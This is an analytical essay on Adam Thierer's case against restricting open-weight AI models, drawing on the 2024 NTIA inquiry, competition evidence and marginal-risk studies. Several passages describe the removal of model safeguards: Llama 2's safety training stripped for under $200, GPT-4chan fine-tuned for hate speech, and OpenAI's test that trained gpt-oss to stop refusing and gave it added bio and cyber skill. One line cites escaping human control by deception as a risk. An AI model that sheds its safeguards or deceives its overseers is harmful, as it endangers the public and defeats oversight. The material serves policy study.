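# Adam Thierer's case for open-source AI and open model weights

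## Thierer and the 2024 US inquiry into open model weights

Adam Thierer is a technology policy analyst in Washington who argues that governments should not restrict AI models that anyone can download. He made this argument most fully in March 2024, when the US Commerce Department sought public comment on what to do about such models. The department advised against restrictions for the time being, but the question has since come up again. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, complained that the issue was getting surprisingly little attention in Washington. Six weeks later, Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asked what a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

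Thierer has covered digital policy since 1991. He is a resident senior fellow on the R Street Institute's technology and innovation team, according to his staff page, *Adam Thierer*. R Street is a nonprofit research organization that calls itself nonpartisan and generally favors free markets. According to an earlier R Street biography, he spent twelve years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, was president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, and worked for the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation. He discussed open models again in August 2026 in R Street's *AI Governance and Open Models*, a podcast about who should control the pace of AI.

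### Open weights and open source

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training on many examples. A company can keep the weights private and control access to the model by letting people use it only through a website or a programming interface. It can also post the weights online for anyone to download.

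The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, ran the 2024 inquiry. According to its final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), people who hold a model's weights can alter the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language that the developer neglected. They can also shrink it or merge it with other models. All this costs far less than training a model from scratch. The same access lets them remove safeguards, and NTIA cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. Users of hosted models can sometimes get round safeguards too, for instance with cleverly written prompts, but the company hosting the model can watch for such attempts and block them.

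Holders of the weights can also run the model on their own computers, without sending data to the developer. A hospital or bank with confidential records has good reason to want this. The developer, in turn, cannot see how people use the model and cannot take it back. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Not everyone who can download a model can run it, however. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models need specialized hardware, while others fit on a personal device.

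An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because a developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data, code and documentation. Someone with only the weights can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. "Open source" in the strict sense requires enough code and information about the data to do both. Thierer often says "open-source AI" when he means models with public weights, and he treats openness as a continuum on which developers should be free to choose where their models fall.

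### Permissionless innovation and its exception

Thierer's view of open models is based on a more general rule, which he calls permissionless innovation. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) defines it as "a general freedom to research and develop new algorithmic capabilities". Under this rule, people may build and release things without asking first, and society deals with harms as they appear. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he uses to mean that innovation generally waits until a regulator has approved the technology.

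Thierer's example of precaution in AI is a proposal to treat algorithmic systems as unlawful by default. Before deploying a system, developers would have to show that it is harmless, then certify it themselves or seek approval. Thierer argues that such a rule would keep some products from appearing, raise prices, slow growth and reduce jobs. He adds that people would also lose what they would have learned by trial and error, which is harder to see. He points to nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation as fields where American regulation cut that learning short.

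Thierer does allow exceptions to permissionless innovation as a default, though. In the same study he grants that precaution "may be needed for specific AI applications that pose serious risks", and his example is pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. Even where precaution is warranted, he thinks soft law (non-binding standards, codes and guidance) could play a major role and may be the only option available.

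This exception applies to a use of AI. A legislature can forbid the police to scan every face in a city without restricting the model that does the scanning. In its 2024 inquiry, NTIA considered whether some models might be so dangerous that nobody should publish their weights. Thierer's contrast between permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle fits that question awkwardly. By precaution he means requiring approval before release, but a government can also allow today's releases while it prepares to stop a later one. NTIA settled on roughly this approach, which fits neither category.

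### From the executive order to the filing

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. One section told the Commerce Secretary, acting through NTIA, to consult the public about a particular class of models with widely available weights, and then to report to the president. The order's name for the class is "dual-use foundation model". A model falls into it if it meets these conditions:

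- It has learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, that is, from raw material without human labels.
- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, a measure of size that for practical purposes counts the weights.
- It applies across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

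The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control by deception. A model remains in the class even if its developer adds safeguards.

The definition's wording about easy modification matters a good deal for open weights, because anyone can modify them. The size condition has become less useful. In July 2024, NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which at eight billion parameters is too small to meet the definition, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is large enough, on a number of benchmarks. Evo, a biological design tool that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, is also too small, with about seven billion parameters.

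The consultation began with NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a request for comment dated February 20, 2024, which gave the public until March 27 to reply. It contains nine numbered questions, most with many sub-questions. In the first, NTIA asked how to define "widely available", for example whether 10,000 organizations must have the weights or a million, and how long it takes for an open model to match a closed one. NTIA then asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and of other software and information sources, and what open weights offer to competition, research, safety and national security. It also asked about the release of other components, such as training data, and whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation. Other questions covered lessons from the history of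 open-source software, which voluntary or regulatory mechanisms would manage the risks, and what part hosting sites such as Hugging Face should play. NTIA also asked how to make plans that would last, and whether a cutoff like the 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations that the executive order had used to identify powerful models would stay useful. The ninth question invited comments on anything the others had missed.

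R Street submitted its comments on March 20. Thierer (2024) wrote them, under the title *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, as a four-part essay rather than working through the list. He argues that open models are general-purpose technologies that other countries will develop whatever the United States does, so American restrictions would reduce the country's innovation and security without controlling the technology. He concludes that government should leave open models free of "arbitrary limitations on their capabilities", stay neutral between open and closed systems, and handle dangers through voluntary standards and measures against harmful uses. He supports this with claims that small developers could not afford to comply with regulation, that weapons information and misinformation circulated long before AI, and that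 China is making progress.

Thierer also objected to the inquiry as "framed improperly". He wrote that the greatest danger would be for the United States to lack these capabilities. As a criticism of NTIA's questions, this is overstated, because the agency had asked how open weights could support national security and what might follow from differences in access between countries. He also thought the agency was contradicting itself, because in April 2023 it had opened a separate inquiry into making AI systems more transparent, and now it seemed to worry that some were too transparent. The two aims are in tension but compatible, since one can want outsiders to be able to inspect a system without wanting everyone to have a copy.

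### What NTIA concluded

NTIA received 332 comments, held two public events and published its report in July 2024. The report assessed marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what people could do anyway. It compared open-weight models with closed models, with other technologies such as search engines and smaller AI models, and with the open models already in circulation. On that basis, NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

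The agency considered whether government should restrict the release of weights, monitor the field and build the capacity to respond, or accept and perhaps promote openness. It chose monitoring, reasoning that a ban would also hamper the research that might show whether a ban was needed. Under the plan, officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set beforehand, and act once a threshold was crossed. A worked example in the report's appendix combines two indicators: how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. In the example, if someone with a specialized master's degree could make the weapon using materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials.

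NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, evidence of danger may arrive only after a dangerous model is out, when nobody can recall its weights. It proposed treating the best closed models as an early warning, since open models tend to reach the same abilities later. It called this interval the "policymaking runway". Commenters in 2024 estimated it at about six months to a year and a half. Hedlin reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months for cyber capabilities. That leaves an agency little time to measure a risk, decide on a response and find the legal authority for it. In 2024 NTIA judged that the federal government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

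Set side by side, the two positions look like this:

| Point | Thierer, March 2024 | NTIA, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict open weights now? | No arbitrary limits on what open models can do | No restriction "at this time" |
| Restrict them later? | Urges forbearance and names no level of risk that would change the answer | Possibly, if marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits |
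| Favor open or closed models? | Neither | Encourage the benefits of openness, perhaps with subsidies |
| Standards and audits | Voluntary standards, revised often, from a process open to all interested parties | Encourage standards; where appropriate and lawful, require audits of certain closed models |
| Where to intervene | On bad outputs and bad actors, not on the underlying model | In many cases downstream of the weights, but on the weights themselves if necessary |
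| Cost of regulation | Weigh it as seriously as the risks of open models | Count the benefits of openness when setting thresholds; demand significant evidence before restricting access |
| Other countries | The United States cannot set AI policy for the world | Restrictions depend heavily on international alignment, so work with allies |

Thierer got what he wanted on the immediate decision. On subsidies, NTIA favored open models more than he had asked, since he wanted the government to favor neither open nor closed models. NTIA's position on audits conflicted with his. He had praised the risk frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the new AI Safety Institute housed there, as ways to improve safety without burdensome mandates, but NTIA was willing to compel some developers to open their models to inspection.

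The deepest difference, in the second row, is that NTIA built its whole plan around what evidence would justify a restriction, while Thierer's filing contains no answer to that question. He could reply that no such threshold is needed because rules should always target how models are used, but his case would then depend on whether such rules can work once the weights are public.

The agreement on the main point also does not show that Thierer influenced the result, because many others had asked for much the same. In its notes, NTIA quotes GitHub, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and many others in favor of judging open models by their marginal risk. GitHub said that the evidence did not support government restrictions. NTIA's notes do not cite the R Street Institute's own filing, but they do cite a joint letter of March 25, which is probably the submission R Street signed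 with Mozilla, the Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups. On later restrictions, the agency's position was closer to that of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which did not want export controls on these models yet but urged the government to have them ready.

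## How open models are said to help innovation and competition

Thierer's economic case for open models begins with what a small developer can do with somebody else's weights. It ends with a warning about who would remain in the market under regulation. It has four steps:

1. Open weights make it cheap to enter the market, because a developer can adapt an existing model instead of training one.
2. Licensing and other compliance duties carry fixed costs, such as audits and legal advice, which a developer must pay whatever its size.
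3. Those costs take a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's.
4. Rules meant for safety can therefore drive out small developers and leave the field to a few large firms.

Thierer's 2024 filing supports these steps mainly by quoting others. For the first, he quotes *Big Tech Isn’t Prepared for A.I.’s Next Chapter* (2023), by the security experts Schneier and Waldo, which discusses LLaMA, a Meta model that leaked soon after its release in February 2023. They wrote that training a new model took tens of thousands of machines and millions of dollars, but that anyone could now customize an existing one on a mid-priced laptop in a few hours. Thierer takes a broader claim from a December 2023 Stanford brief by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who credit open models with distributing power, catalyzing innovation and ensuring transparency.

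Thierer relies on Ben Brooks for his point about compliance costs. Brooks argued in *Open-Source AI Is Good for Us* (2024) that people working from "dorm rooms and dining tables" could not meet proposed licensing rules. Thierer introduces him as an "open source developer", but Stability AI, a company known for its open image generators, lists him as its head of public policy in its comment to NTIA. The company had a commercial interest in defeating such rules, though Brooks may still be right about small developers.

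The last step in the argument comes from Jeremy Howard, founding researcher at the nonprofit fast.ai. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he called licensing "a potent centralization force". Newcomers would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing ones, and established companies might capture the board that grants it. He feared that only a few firms would be able to work at the frontier of AI.

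A week after the filing, R Street Institute's *Policymakers Should Let Open Source Play a Role in the AI Revolution* added that open systems keep proprietary companies "on their toes". It cited a rise in venture capital for open-source AI startups from $900 million in 2022 to $2.9 billion in 2023.

Thierer leaves out a remark by Schneier and Waldo that limits the first step of his argument. They wrote that open source "isn't very good at original innovations", although its community can be overwhelming once it picks one up. Adapting LLaMA was cheap because Meta had already paid to train it.

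### The weight of a fixed cost

A hypothetical example illustrates the second and third steps. Suppose a new rule costs every AI developer $1 million a year. That is half the budget of a developer with $2 million a year, but only 0.1% of the budget of one with $1 billion. The smaller developer may have to drop its product or sell itself to a company that can afford the legal costs.

Thierer has since applied this reasoning to AI regulation in general. Testifying to Congress in May, Thierer (2025) asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage who faces hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats. In his September testimony, he quoted the line that "paperwork favors the powerful". R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* (2025) cites the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, as the precedent and says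 its costs fell hardest on small firms.

The example holds only if the small developer has to pay. Legislators can exempt small developers, as California's tried to do with SB 1047, an AI safety bill vetoed in 2024. The blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the bill's duties fell only on companies training giant foundation models, for whom testing would cost little compared with training. The example is also weaker for frontier developers, because Howard put the price of training a powerful model at around $100 million in 2023, and a $1 million expense is minor for a company that can spend that much. His objection to licensing still stands, because it is about the power to refuse permission, not the size of the fee.

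A rule that exempts small developers could still hurt them. In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), the electrical engineer Parth Nobel and the law professors Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma argue that open-weight frontier models could not have met SB 1047's duties at all, because a developer cannot patch copies already in circulation or enforce safeguards on them. Astral Codex Ten read the bill as less strict, saying that the duty to be able to shut a model down covered only copies still in the company's possession, so the company could publish the weights. But Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma also had monitoring and other duties after release in mind. If they are right, Meta might have kept its largest models private, and exempt small developers could not have adapted them. This seems a better argument for Thierer's conclusion than the one about fixed costs, since an exemption for small firms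 would not solve this problem.

### Favoring neither open nor closed models

Thierer advises government to adopt "technological agnosticism". He argues that no formula lets policymakers get the amount of openness "just right", so they should favor neither open nor closed systems. Each has its own benefits, and he wants both to evolve "organically".

The conclusion also assumes that developers left alone will come closer to the right amount of openness than officials would, which is open to doubt. A company deciding whether to publish its weights has little reason to consider how much strangers would gain by building on them, which leads to too little openness, or how much strangers would suffer if someone misused them, which leads to too much. Thierer could reply that officials know even less than companies do about these gains and harms, and his filing does end with a call for "policy humility".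 But the lack of a formula does not show that governments judge these matters worse than markets do.

Neutrality is also hard to define. A rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a faulty model would not mention openness, but only developers of closed models could obey it. Thierer seems to want rules that are neutral in effect, since he warns NTIA against placing "too great a burden on open AI systems". That might require exemptions for open models, which developers of closed models would call favoritism.

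Since 2025 the federal government has gone well beyond neutrality on open models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says, "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values" (quoted in FedScoop, 2025). Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the support as unexpected, because some in the administration worried that China was benefiting from American openness. Thierer's institute, R Street, welcomed the support, and its *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* lists encouragement of "open-source AI in particular" among the plan's notable recommendations. Thierer's colleague Haiman Wong has proposed federal guidelines for deploying open models, partnerships to develop validation methods for them, and "risk-tiered" liability protection, according to R Street Institute's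 *R Street suggests path for ‘navigating’ open-source AI debate*. Schneier and Waldo, whom Thierer quotes in support, also wanted governments to offer open developers rewards and hackathons.

Publishing security guidance for open models, or repealing a rule that they cannot meet, is compatible with agnosticism because it leaves developers to choose between open and closed models. Liability protection reserved for open models would favor them, as would a government effort to make sure that leading open models exist, so anyone who accepts the 2024 filing's stated position should oppose both.

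### Inspecting a model and possessing it

Thierer charges that officials contradict themselves when they fault closed models as opaque and open ones as too transparent. His charge depends on treating openness as a single quantity, since it would be odd to want both more and less of the same thing.

*Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel and colleagues, divides an AI system into computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model), operational records, applications and the people involved. Each of these can be more or less open. A company could publish its test results and describe its training data while keeping the weights private. It could also release the weights and withhold that information, which is close to what most developers of open models do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases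 and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

People who download an open model without its training data can test it for bias but may be unable to find out where the bias came from. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a model that often uses the word "delve". This may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders without the data can only guess. An official who thinks an open model is too easy to obtain can therefore also think it is too hard to understand.

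Thierer's complaint has some force, because outsiders can inspect a closed model only on its owner's terms. As Nobel and colleagues acknowledge, the company decides who gets access and how much, and it often keeps the findings to itself. With open weights, nobody can take back a downloaded copy from a researcher who publishes something embarrassing. The usual way to let outsiders inspect a model without releasing it to everyone is a compulsory audit, but Thierer prefers voluntary standards. For someone who rules out compulsion, publishing the weights may well be the most dependable way left to allow independent scrutiny.

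### What open weights leave concentrated

The missing training data matters for competition too. Nobel and colleagues accept that open weights lower barriers to entry, and they name Goldman Sachs, AT&T and DoorDash as companies using Llama for work such as customer service and document review. But they deny that this makes those companies, or anyone else, rivals of Meta. Building a model's successor or changing its basic design requires the original data, so even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into a competitor to Llama 3. Ordinary open-source software does let outsiders build competing products. For example, Apple could build the core of macOS on code that others had published because it had the source code and not just the finished programs.

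Meta's license also required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get its permission to use Llama 3.2, which shut out the firms best placed to challenge Meta. The authors compare this with Chromium, Google's open-source browser project. Brave and Microsoft's Edge are both built on Chromium, and Google has gained outsized influence over how the web develops.

Their fear about Meta in particular has not come true. In August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. Other firms did not need Llama's training data, because they could train their own models. But only organizations with a great deal of money can do that. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost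 of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and says that universities are essentially unable to work with the most advanced systems. Howard himself lists forces that concentrate the industry without help from regulators. Google has more data than anyone else, designs its own chips, runs its own data centers and learns from the people who use its products.

Developers who build on open weights also depend on someone continuing to publish them. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025), Brooks complained that Meta now cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models. He blamed a precautionary attitude among companies as well as regulators. No license requirement forced Meta to withhold the models, so defeating licensing would not guarantee that companies publish frontier weights.

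Many of the largest companies support open weights, which is surprising if regulation protects incumbents and open models threaten them. An industry letter that Microsoft published in 2026 argues that open weights strengthen competition and keep the gains from AI from collecting in a few hands. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the signers include Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, so they can profit whichever model a customer picks. Their support fits the view of Nobel and colleagues that technology giants can use openness in one part of the system to entrench their power in another.

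### Prices and use in 2026

The evidence for Thierer's case is strongest on price. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, reports that on September 1, 2026, closed models took the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, and open models the next four. The best open model trailed the leader by three points and cost 60% as much. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts the Chinese model GLM 5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost, but it doesn't name a benchmark.

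Prices have also fallen across the market. Business Standard (2026), reporting on an earlier edition of Mozilla's study, says the price of performance comparable to GPT-4 fell in three years from about $20 to about $0.40 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process). Mozilla attributes much of the decline to Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, which cut prices sharply in 2024 and forced others to respond. R Street meant this kind of pressure when it referred to keeping companies on their toes, although better chips and software presumably lowered prices too. The pressure may not last, since DeepSeek raised its price for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on August 16, which Mozilla calls the first increase in the list price of an open model.

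Open models were 10 to 100 times cheaper than closed ones in 2025, but their share of OpenRouter's traffic mostly stayed between 22% and 25%, according to the investor Tunguz (2025). He quoted OpenRouter's conclusion that closed providers kept their pricing power for the most important work. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz reports that open models had 69.1% of the tokens in 2026. That August, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests. However, OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and compare prices daily, so they probably move to cheap models sooner than a bank or a hospital would.

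The evidence partly supports the claim about easy entry. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites more than two million models on the hosting site Hugging Face, though a lightly adjusted copy counts the same as a model trained from scratch. People with less hardware are still limited to weaker models. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top of the index, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below.

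Mozilla and the research firm SlashData also surveyed about 1,400 developers and found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, so for many developers the two are complements. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools rather than weak models. The most common obstacle, named by 27%, was the cost of infrastructure or computing. Another 26% named "security, privacy, or compliance concerns", a category too broad to show how much regulation contributes. Washington considered banning open weights in 2026 but did not, so these figures describe a market without the licensing that Thierer fears. His prediction about how licensing would affect small developers remains untested.

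## His reply on misuse: regulate uses and users, not models

Rules that burden small developers could still be worth having if open models were dangerous enough. Thierer accepts that people may misuse the models, and he grants that the risks "deserve to be taken seriously", but he doesn't think they justify restricting the models themselves.

Thierer begins his reply with older media, pointing out that instructions for building dangerous weapons have appeared in books, magazines, blog posts and online videos. He also traces misinformation back to the printing press. He raises but sets aside the question of whether the First Amendment would let the government regulate such speech at all. He concedes that open models could make these problems worse, but says they might also help solve them.

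He then borrows Howard's premise that, with general-purpose models, "we cannot ensure safety of the model itself" and can only try to secure its use. A model that can write a genuine letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one, and nothing in the weights separates the two. Thierer concludes that policy should focus on "bad outputs and bad actors". He adds that open systems help people find and fix vulnerabilities quickly, and that regulation could cut this trial and error short.

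Thierer's argument from older media is not enough to make his case, because it shows that the dangers existed before open models but not how much the models add to them. For example, a model might be able to tell a novice why an experiment failed, which a book can't do.

### Marginal risk, in both directions

Thierer cites a paper about exactly this gap. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for working out the marginal risk of an open model:

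1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models or older tools.
5. Consider how easily new defenses could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

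Thierer's comparison with books and printing presses supports his argument only through step two. Kapoor and colleagues provide some support for step four, citing two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve access, compared with the internet, to the information needed for a biological attack.

They also assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. This finding doesn't clear open models because, as they said, an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. But such a study can't show on its own that open models have increased the risk, so they asked researchers to gather the missing evidence. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) similarly recommends amplifying the benefits of open models while further assessing their marginal risks.

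Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the models too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged the risk considerable for sexualized images of real people made without their consent. People were fine-tuning open image models to depict particular victims, often on ordinary laptops, and could easily get round any guardrails.

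Thierer quotes the paper on uncertainty and compliance burdens but leaves out the finding about images, which partly supports his position. The authors thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models, and they favored action against the images and against models tailored to produce them. But a tailored model is also a set of weights, so a ban on sharing it would restrict a model as well as a use. Thierer could probably accept such a ban because the model's purpose is plain, but he would have to give up a strict division between models and uses.

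### Voluntary standards first, law as a backstop

Thierer wants developers, researchers and officials to agree on safety practices and keep revising them. He would turn to law for harder problems, but "only after other approaches have been exhausted". His model is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and managing AI risks. He likes that NIST issues its frameworks in numbered versions, as companies do with software, because rules often go unchanged for years. He wants NIST and NTIA to keep convening "multistakeholder" processes, in which companies, academics, officials and other interested parties work out such guidance together.

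For open developers in particular, he recommends six practices from Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*:

- Take a stand against unethical uses and enforce it.
- Teach users about the harms specific to the project.
- Consider technical restrictions on use.
- Make use of developers' concern for their reputation.
- Have hosting platforms publish policies on downstream uses and enforce them consistently.
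- Publicize and study "Ethical Source" licenses, which try to control what people do with the software.

Thierer calls these "sensible guidelines", but Widder and colleagues called them "tentative ideas" whose effectiveness other researchers should study. They drew these ideas from eleven interviews with members of one open-source project that makes software for deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. The interviews are not very encouraging. The project's leaders banned people who asked for help with pornography, but one admitted that people using the software for that purpose would not announce it. A leader ignored the pornographic uses he saw in crash reports because the reports helped him improve the program. Many members saw no point in technical restrictions that others could remove, although one thought they would stop users who couldn't program.

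Thierer also counted on the AI Safety Institute, which NIST had just set up, to coordinate this work. In the fall of 2024, R Street's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism* noted that Congress had not formally authorized the institute or its functions. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers, so part of what Thierer wanted has survived. But the change also shows how easily a new administration can redirect a body that was not established by statute.

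Voluntary practice is also uneven. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) report in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. OpenAI, by contrast, ran elaborate misuse tests on the open model it released in August 2025 and published the results. Voluntary standards allowed both choices, and one developer's precautions don't reduce the risk from a model that another has already released.

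### What counts as regulating the model

California's SB 1047 illustrates the kind of law Thierer opposes. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), the bill would have required developers of covered models to hire an outside auditor every year, send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance, and report safety incidents. It would also have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

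R Street welcomed Governor Newsom's veto of the bill. It objected that the bill treated "the very act of creating powerful computational systems as inherently risky", regardless of how they were used. It argued that regulation should address real-world outputs rather than underlying capabilities. Thierer takes the same position in his filing, citing his 2023 commentary, "The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation". R Street preferred to rely on the agencies that already oversee AI in aircraft, medicine and cars, with lawsuits as a further deterrent.

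The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought critics had this backwards. Newsom had raised a similar objection, and Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill restricted no functions at all. It addressed only whether a model was safe to release, and a developer who had met that test was "in the clear". In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard explains why a test at release still isn't neutral. He distinguishes releasing a model from deploying it in a product or service. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly deploy their models without releasing them, so a law aimed at release would barely affect them and would fall on their open competitors.

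R Street's description fits some parts of the bill better than others. Neither protecting an employee who reports a danger nor reporting an accident limits what a model can do. The agencies R Street prefers can supervise an airline or a drug company that uses AI, but no such agency supervises a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

### After the weights are out

David Evan Harris, a University of California, Berkeley scholar who used to work at Meta, has made the most direct case against open weights. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, stresses the same loss of monitoring, safeguards and recall that NTIA later described. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can also close abusers' accounts, limit how much each user produces and fix weaknesses as people find them. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machine, and the user can train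 that copy to be better at causing harm.

One of his examples is GPT-4chan, which its creator built on an open model and trained to produce hate speech. Hugging Face eventually took it down, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it remained available elsewhere.

This is a serious problem for a policy of trial and error, which depends on being able to correct mistakes. A developer who learns from a bad release can make the next model safer, but people can still use the old one. Likewise, NIST can improve its framework, but that won't change the copies of models people have already downloaded.

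Thierer claims that openness helps people fix flaws, but this applies to only one of the two kinds of harm that Widder and colleagues, whom he cites, distinguish. The first kind comes from how developers build software, such as a bug or a biased algorithm, and the second from how people use it. Open code helps with the first because outsiders can inspect it and trace a fault to particular lines. It doesn't help when the software works correctly and the user means harm, and it saves that user the trouble of building the tool. Thierer cites Widder and colleagues when he acknowledges "significant challenges" in constraining downstream uses. In the next sentence he reaffirms the use-based approach without saying how to overcome them.

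His institute, R Street, similarly concedes in *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* that often no single entity is responsible for the security or ethical use of an open system, which can make responses to misuse slower and less consistent. The liability protection the institute has proposed for open developers would also weaken the lawsuits it relies on as a deterrent. Some harms involve no bad actor. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often failed to catch the change.

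Harris's remedy is drastic, however. He wants to pause open releases, license the more powerful models, and make developers liable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". His suggested criteria would class a model as higher-risk if, for example, it cost more than $100,000 to train or had more than 10 billion parameters. That would include the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was unremarkable even in 2024. He would allow a release once the developer could show that nobody can repurpose the model for harmful misuse. If Howard is right about general-purpose models, no developer could show this, and the rule would amount to a ban on releasing capable ones.

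Thierer could adopt some of Harris's other proposals without giving up anything. Harris wants platforms to label synthetic content, because someone who makes a fake video needs a platform to spread it. He also wants suppliers of genetic material to learn how to keep their products out of attacks, because someone who designs a pathogen needs those products to make it. These controls work against models that are already in circulation, which rules about future releases can't do. This seems to be the best form of the use-based approach, but Thierer's filing mentions no such controls.

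### Testing the worst case

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much harm a determined attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b, an open model the company was about to release. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch.

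First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on hacking exercises. They compared both versions with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model whose refusals they had also removed. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help toward creating known biological threats.

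The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open R1 model with browsing. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. The researchers concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them.

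Harris was therefore right about safeguards, at least against a well-funded attacker, and Thierer had reason to doubt that this release would add much danger. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the researchers did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so they probably overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added.

Comparing each new model to the last has a more general problem. If every release adds three points to what its predecessors could do, each one may look acceptable while the total danger keeps rising. A fixed threshold guards against this, and OpenAI used one as well. But when it published the study, the company was already treating another of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. A finding about gpt-oss in 2025 is weak evidence about an open model that matches later systems.

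### Making the model itself safer

Howard's premise was that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model. Developers usually teach a model to refuse after it has already learned the dangerous material, which leaves the knowledge in the model for an attacker to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried keeping that material out of the training data from the start.

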